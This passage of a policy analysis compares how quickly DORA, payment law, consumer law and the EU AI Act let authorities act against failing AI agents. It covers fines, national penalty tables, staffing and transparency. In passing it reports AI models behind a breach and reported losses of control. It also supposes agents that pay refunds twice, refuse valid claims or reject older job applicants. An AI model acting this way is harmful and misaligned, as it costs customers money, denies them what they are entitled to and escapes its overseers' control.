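In OpenAI's case, the authority with AI-specific powers sent formal questions first. The AI Office sent its requests on 24 August, 34 days after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general demanded documents in September, and the US Federal Trade Commission did so on 14 October, 85 days after the admission. The two US authorities used consumer protection powers they had held for decades, while the AI Office had gained its powers only on 2 August. The comparison is imperfect because the Office wrote to several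 developers and asked about more than the breach, but it suggests that authorities do not always act sooner under older law.

### The first fine under DORA

On 14 July 2026 Austria's Financial Market Authority (FMA) announced a €42,000 fine on Western Union International Bank, the money transfer company's Vienna-based bank, for repeatedly sending its initial and intermediate reports on major incidents too late (FMA, 2026). The FMA did not fine the bank for the incidents themselves, and it did not disclose what caused them, how many reports were late or how long the delays were. It used an accelerated procedure, and the fine is final.

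This appears to be the only DORA fine that an authority has published so far. Tsoutsoukis writes that authorities have begun to issue compulsion payments to force firms to comply, but he names no case. Some sanctions may also be secret. Article 54 of DORA requires authorities to publish penalties once no appeal is possible, but they can delay publication, withhold the firm's name or publish nothing if publicity would be disproportionate or threaten financial stability.

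The FMA announced the fine just under 18 months after DORA began to apply, so it acted within 18 months of the earliest late report. That is similar to the 14 months in Knight's case and much faster than the penalties on TSB, but the breach was far simpler because DORA sets the deadlines in hours and the authority knows when each report arrived. To fine the refund bank for poor change control, a supervisor would have to examine its contract with the developer, its tests, its alerts and its logs, and the bank might then appeal.

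If other authorities also start by fining banks for late reports, banks may learn to file promptly before they learn to control their agents. A bank that reported on time but had no alerts could avoid a fine for months, while a bank with better controls was fined for filing a day late.

One fine is a small number compared with the 3,383 major incidents that firms reported in 2025. Many of those incidents probably involved no breach, and supervisors correct many weaknesses privately, so the gap does not mean that supervisors ignored the rest. But with only one fine, other banks have almost no public examples of breaches punished under DORA.

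### Penalties that depend on the country

DORA sets the same duties across the EU but leaves the size of fines to national law. Article 50 requires penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" and gives authorities minimum powers, such as ordering a firm to stop a practice or naming it publicly. Authorities can also sanction members of the firm's board. Under Article 51, an authority choosing a penalty must consider, where relevant, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether the firm cooperated and any losses to third parties. The €0.4 million that the refund bank's customers did not receive could therefore increase the bank's fine, but none of the fine would go to them.

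The law firm DLA Piper's *DORA Penalty Regimes* (November 2025) found large differences between countries' penalty rules. The table adds Portugal, from a legal briefing published by Chambers, and Austria, from regalert.today's *DORA Enforcement Act (DORA-VG)* (2024). The last column applies each rule to a bank with a yearly turnover of €2 billion.

| Country | Maximum fine for a firm | Maximum for this bank |
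|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | €200 million |
| Belgium | €5 million or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher | €200 million |
| Portugal | €5 million, 10% of turnover or three times the gain from the breach, whichever is highest | At least €200 million |
| Austria | 1% of turnover | €20 million |
| Finland | 10% of turnover, but no more than €10 million | €10 million |
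| Germany | €5 million | €5 million |
| Czech Republic | About €2 million | About €2 million |

The same failure could therefore cost the bank a hundred times more in Italy than in the Czech Republic. Neither route consistently has the higher maximum penalty. The AI Act's maximum for this bank would be €60 million in every country, which is 12 times Germany's DORA limit but less than a third of Italy's.

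Some countries were also slow to create penalties. Member states had to notify the EU of their penalty laws by 17 January 2025, the day DORA began to apply. DLA Piper found that in November 2025 France still had no penalty rules under Article 50 and Spain had only a draft.

The Commission had already started proceedings in March against 13 countries over the DORA Directive, a companion law that adapts older financial legislation to DORA. They were Belgium, Bulgaria, Denmark, Greece, Spain, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania and Slovenia (European Commission, *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, 2025). According to the news agency Europa Press, it sent second warnings to Spain, France and Portugal in December and gave Spain two months to act before a possible referral to the EU's Court of Justice.

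Portugal published its law on 23 December 2025, eleven months after DORA began to apply. In Spain, the lower house of parliament published the government's bill, *Proyecto de Ley por la que se modifican diversas leyes* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), on 27 July 2026 and gave members until 9 September to propose amendments. The bill would create Spain's sanctions for breaches of DORA, so when it was published, Spanish banks had been subject to DORA's duties for 18 months without these sanctions. Supervisors could presumably still use their general powers over banks in the meantime, and the ECB supervises the largest ones.

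### Payments to the people harmed

The customers in the refund case would get their money soonest under payment law, which requires unauthorised payments to be refunded by the next business day. A customer who reported an unauthorised payment on Monday morning should have had the money by Tuesday evening, about when the supervisor received its first DORA report. Disputes about undelivered goods follow slower rules.

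Customers of companies outside banking usually have to sue or settle to get compensation. Jake Moffatt waited 15 months for the award against Air Canada, and Megan Garcia's family settled with Character Technologies and Google 15 months after she sued. Neither claimant needed an AI-specific law or prior action by a regulator.

### Staff and standing contact

Supervisors need enough staff to use their powers. The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in late July 2026, Soares reported just before the office's enforcement powers began. Its regulation and compliance team had 34 people and its AI safety team had 38. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, put the number working on enforcement at about 35. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which would roughly double the enforcement staff, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

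These staff enforce the Act against every developer of a general-purpose model in the EU. Since the Omnibus, the Office also supervises most agents that these developers build on their own models. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She predicted that the first three to six months of enforcement would "set the tone for years". After four months, the Commission has not fined OpenAI or Anthropic.

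The Commission also faces political pressure that a national bank supervisor seldom faces. When it announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Before fining a US developer, the Commission may want a stronger case than the FMA needed against Western Union.

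National AI authorities are further behind. EU governments had to designate them by August 2025, and delays in doing so were among the reasons for the Omnibus. Spain's government approved a bill to adapt national law to the Act only in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Informe normativa 2T26* (2026), a report by the consultancy Management Solutions. The delay would affect banks less than other companies, because their financial supervisors will normally enforce the high-risk rules. It matters more to someone whose job application an agent rejects, since employers have no equivalent supervisor.

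Banking supervisors start with far more contact. The ECB has a joint team of its own staff and national supervisors for each large bank it supervises, and the team deals with the same bank year after year. Smaller banks also have to send information regularly. The Austrian regulator, the FMA, required complete registers of technology suppliers by 13 March 2026, according to its *DORA* web page. It then asked all the smaller banks for their strategy on supplier risk and their plans for leaving suppliers by 29 May. If the refund bank were one of them, the FMA would already have known which developer it used and how it planned to replace the model.

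A bank supervisor's advantage is mostly that it knows the bank. It may know who runs the refund service but have nobody who can tell whether an update made a model more likely to refuse valid claims. The shortage of technical expertise that Gardhouse and colleagues describe under the AI Act could affect a bank supervisor just as much.

### Speed and the years before a law applies

DORA was already in place for agents partly because lawmakers started on it earlier. The Commission proposed it in September 2020, seven months before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. DORA and the AI Act's duties for model developers both began to apply about 52 months after they were proposed, so most of DORA's lead over those duties comes from its earlier start. The AI Act's high-risk rules are much slower, at about 80 months from proposal to application.

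Supporters of existing rules can reply that those years are over, and that a customer who loses money now needs a law already in force. General wording also stays useful longer, since DORA can cover refund agents even if its drafters did not foresee them. An act written around today's agents might be out of date by the time it applied.

This is a strong reply for the duties that DORA already contains, but it does not help with gaps such as an insurer's wrong refusals or a developer's unannounced update. Closing those gaps would probably also require new legislation, which on this record takes about four years from proposal to application. An authority that waits for a serious failure before proposing a rule would leave customers without one for most of that time.

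### Supervision in private and accountability in public

The ECB acted quickly in July when it wrote to large banks about AI-driven cyberattacks and published the letter. The banks sent their action plans only to the ECB, so customers cannot tell which banks had good plans or what the ECB did about weak ones.

Supervisors have good reason to keep these reports confidential, because a bank that expected every admission to become public might have its lawyers rewrite each report before sending it. In the first hours of an agent failure, a frank but incomplete notification is more useful than a polished one. The case for confidentiality is weaker a month later, once the bank has stopped the agent, repaid customers and found the cause. Other banks that use the same model could then learn from an account of what went wrong, even if it didn't name the bank.

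The law allows authorities to publish more than they have. In a published answer about Article 54 of DORA (EIOPA's *2790*), the Commission described publishing supervisory decisions as "an act of transparency and accountability" and explained that authorities can publish decisions other than penalties. For example, they could publish an order telling a bank to cap its agent's payments, if national law allowed it.

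AI-specific law does not always make more information public than older law. California keeps individual SB 53 reports confidential, and the public learned of OpenAI's reported losses of control through a lawsuit under much older law. The AI Office must publish its decisions about the agents it supervises, but how much detail they will contain won't be clear until it has issued some.

### Speed outside finance

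Finance is an unusually favourable place to test existing rules because banks need a licence and report regularly to supervisors who can question them at any time. An employer whose recruitment agent starts rejecting applicants over 50 has no such licence, reporting duty or supervisor.

Makers of medical devices in the EU must already report most serious incidents within 15 days, and that rule would cover an agent that counts as a medical device. It probably would not cover an agent that only books hospital appointments, even if the agent gave urgent patients the last appointments.

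The Digital Services Act regulates how large online platforms handle illegal content and other risks. In January 2026 the Commission used it to open a formal investigation into X after sexualised images made with the AI tool Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. That was seven months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act against model developers. A small company whose photo app deletes its users' pictures would not face such an investigation, although it might have to report the loss under data protection law.

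Supporters of existing rules could propose that other industries copy DORA. This may well be a good idea, but employers and hospitals would need new legislation first. The proposal would therefore lack the advantage of already being in force, and would have to be judged against the AI Act on its content.

### Acting quickly against the wrong company

In the refund case, the duties with the shortest deadlines all fall on the bank, while the developer that sent the update may have to answer only what its contract requires. This is partly because authorities can reach a licensed bank in their own country far more easily than a developer in California.

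There is also a good argument for the supervisor to start with the bank. The bank gave the agent power over payments, and only the bank can stop the agent, restore the documents and repay customers within hours. If the supervisor questioned the developer first, the agent would keep paying refunds twice in the meantime.

Supporters of AI-specific law can answer that this protects only one bank at a time. If dozens of banks use the same model, each has to discover the same fault, stop its agent and persuade the developer to listen. A duty on the developer to test updates and announce them could spare the banks much of that work.

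The AI Act does not expressly require model developers to announce updates, so this answer supports a better AI law more than it supports the current Act. Unless the bank's contract required notice, the developer could send another update without telling anyone.
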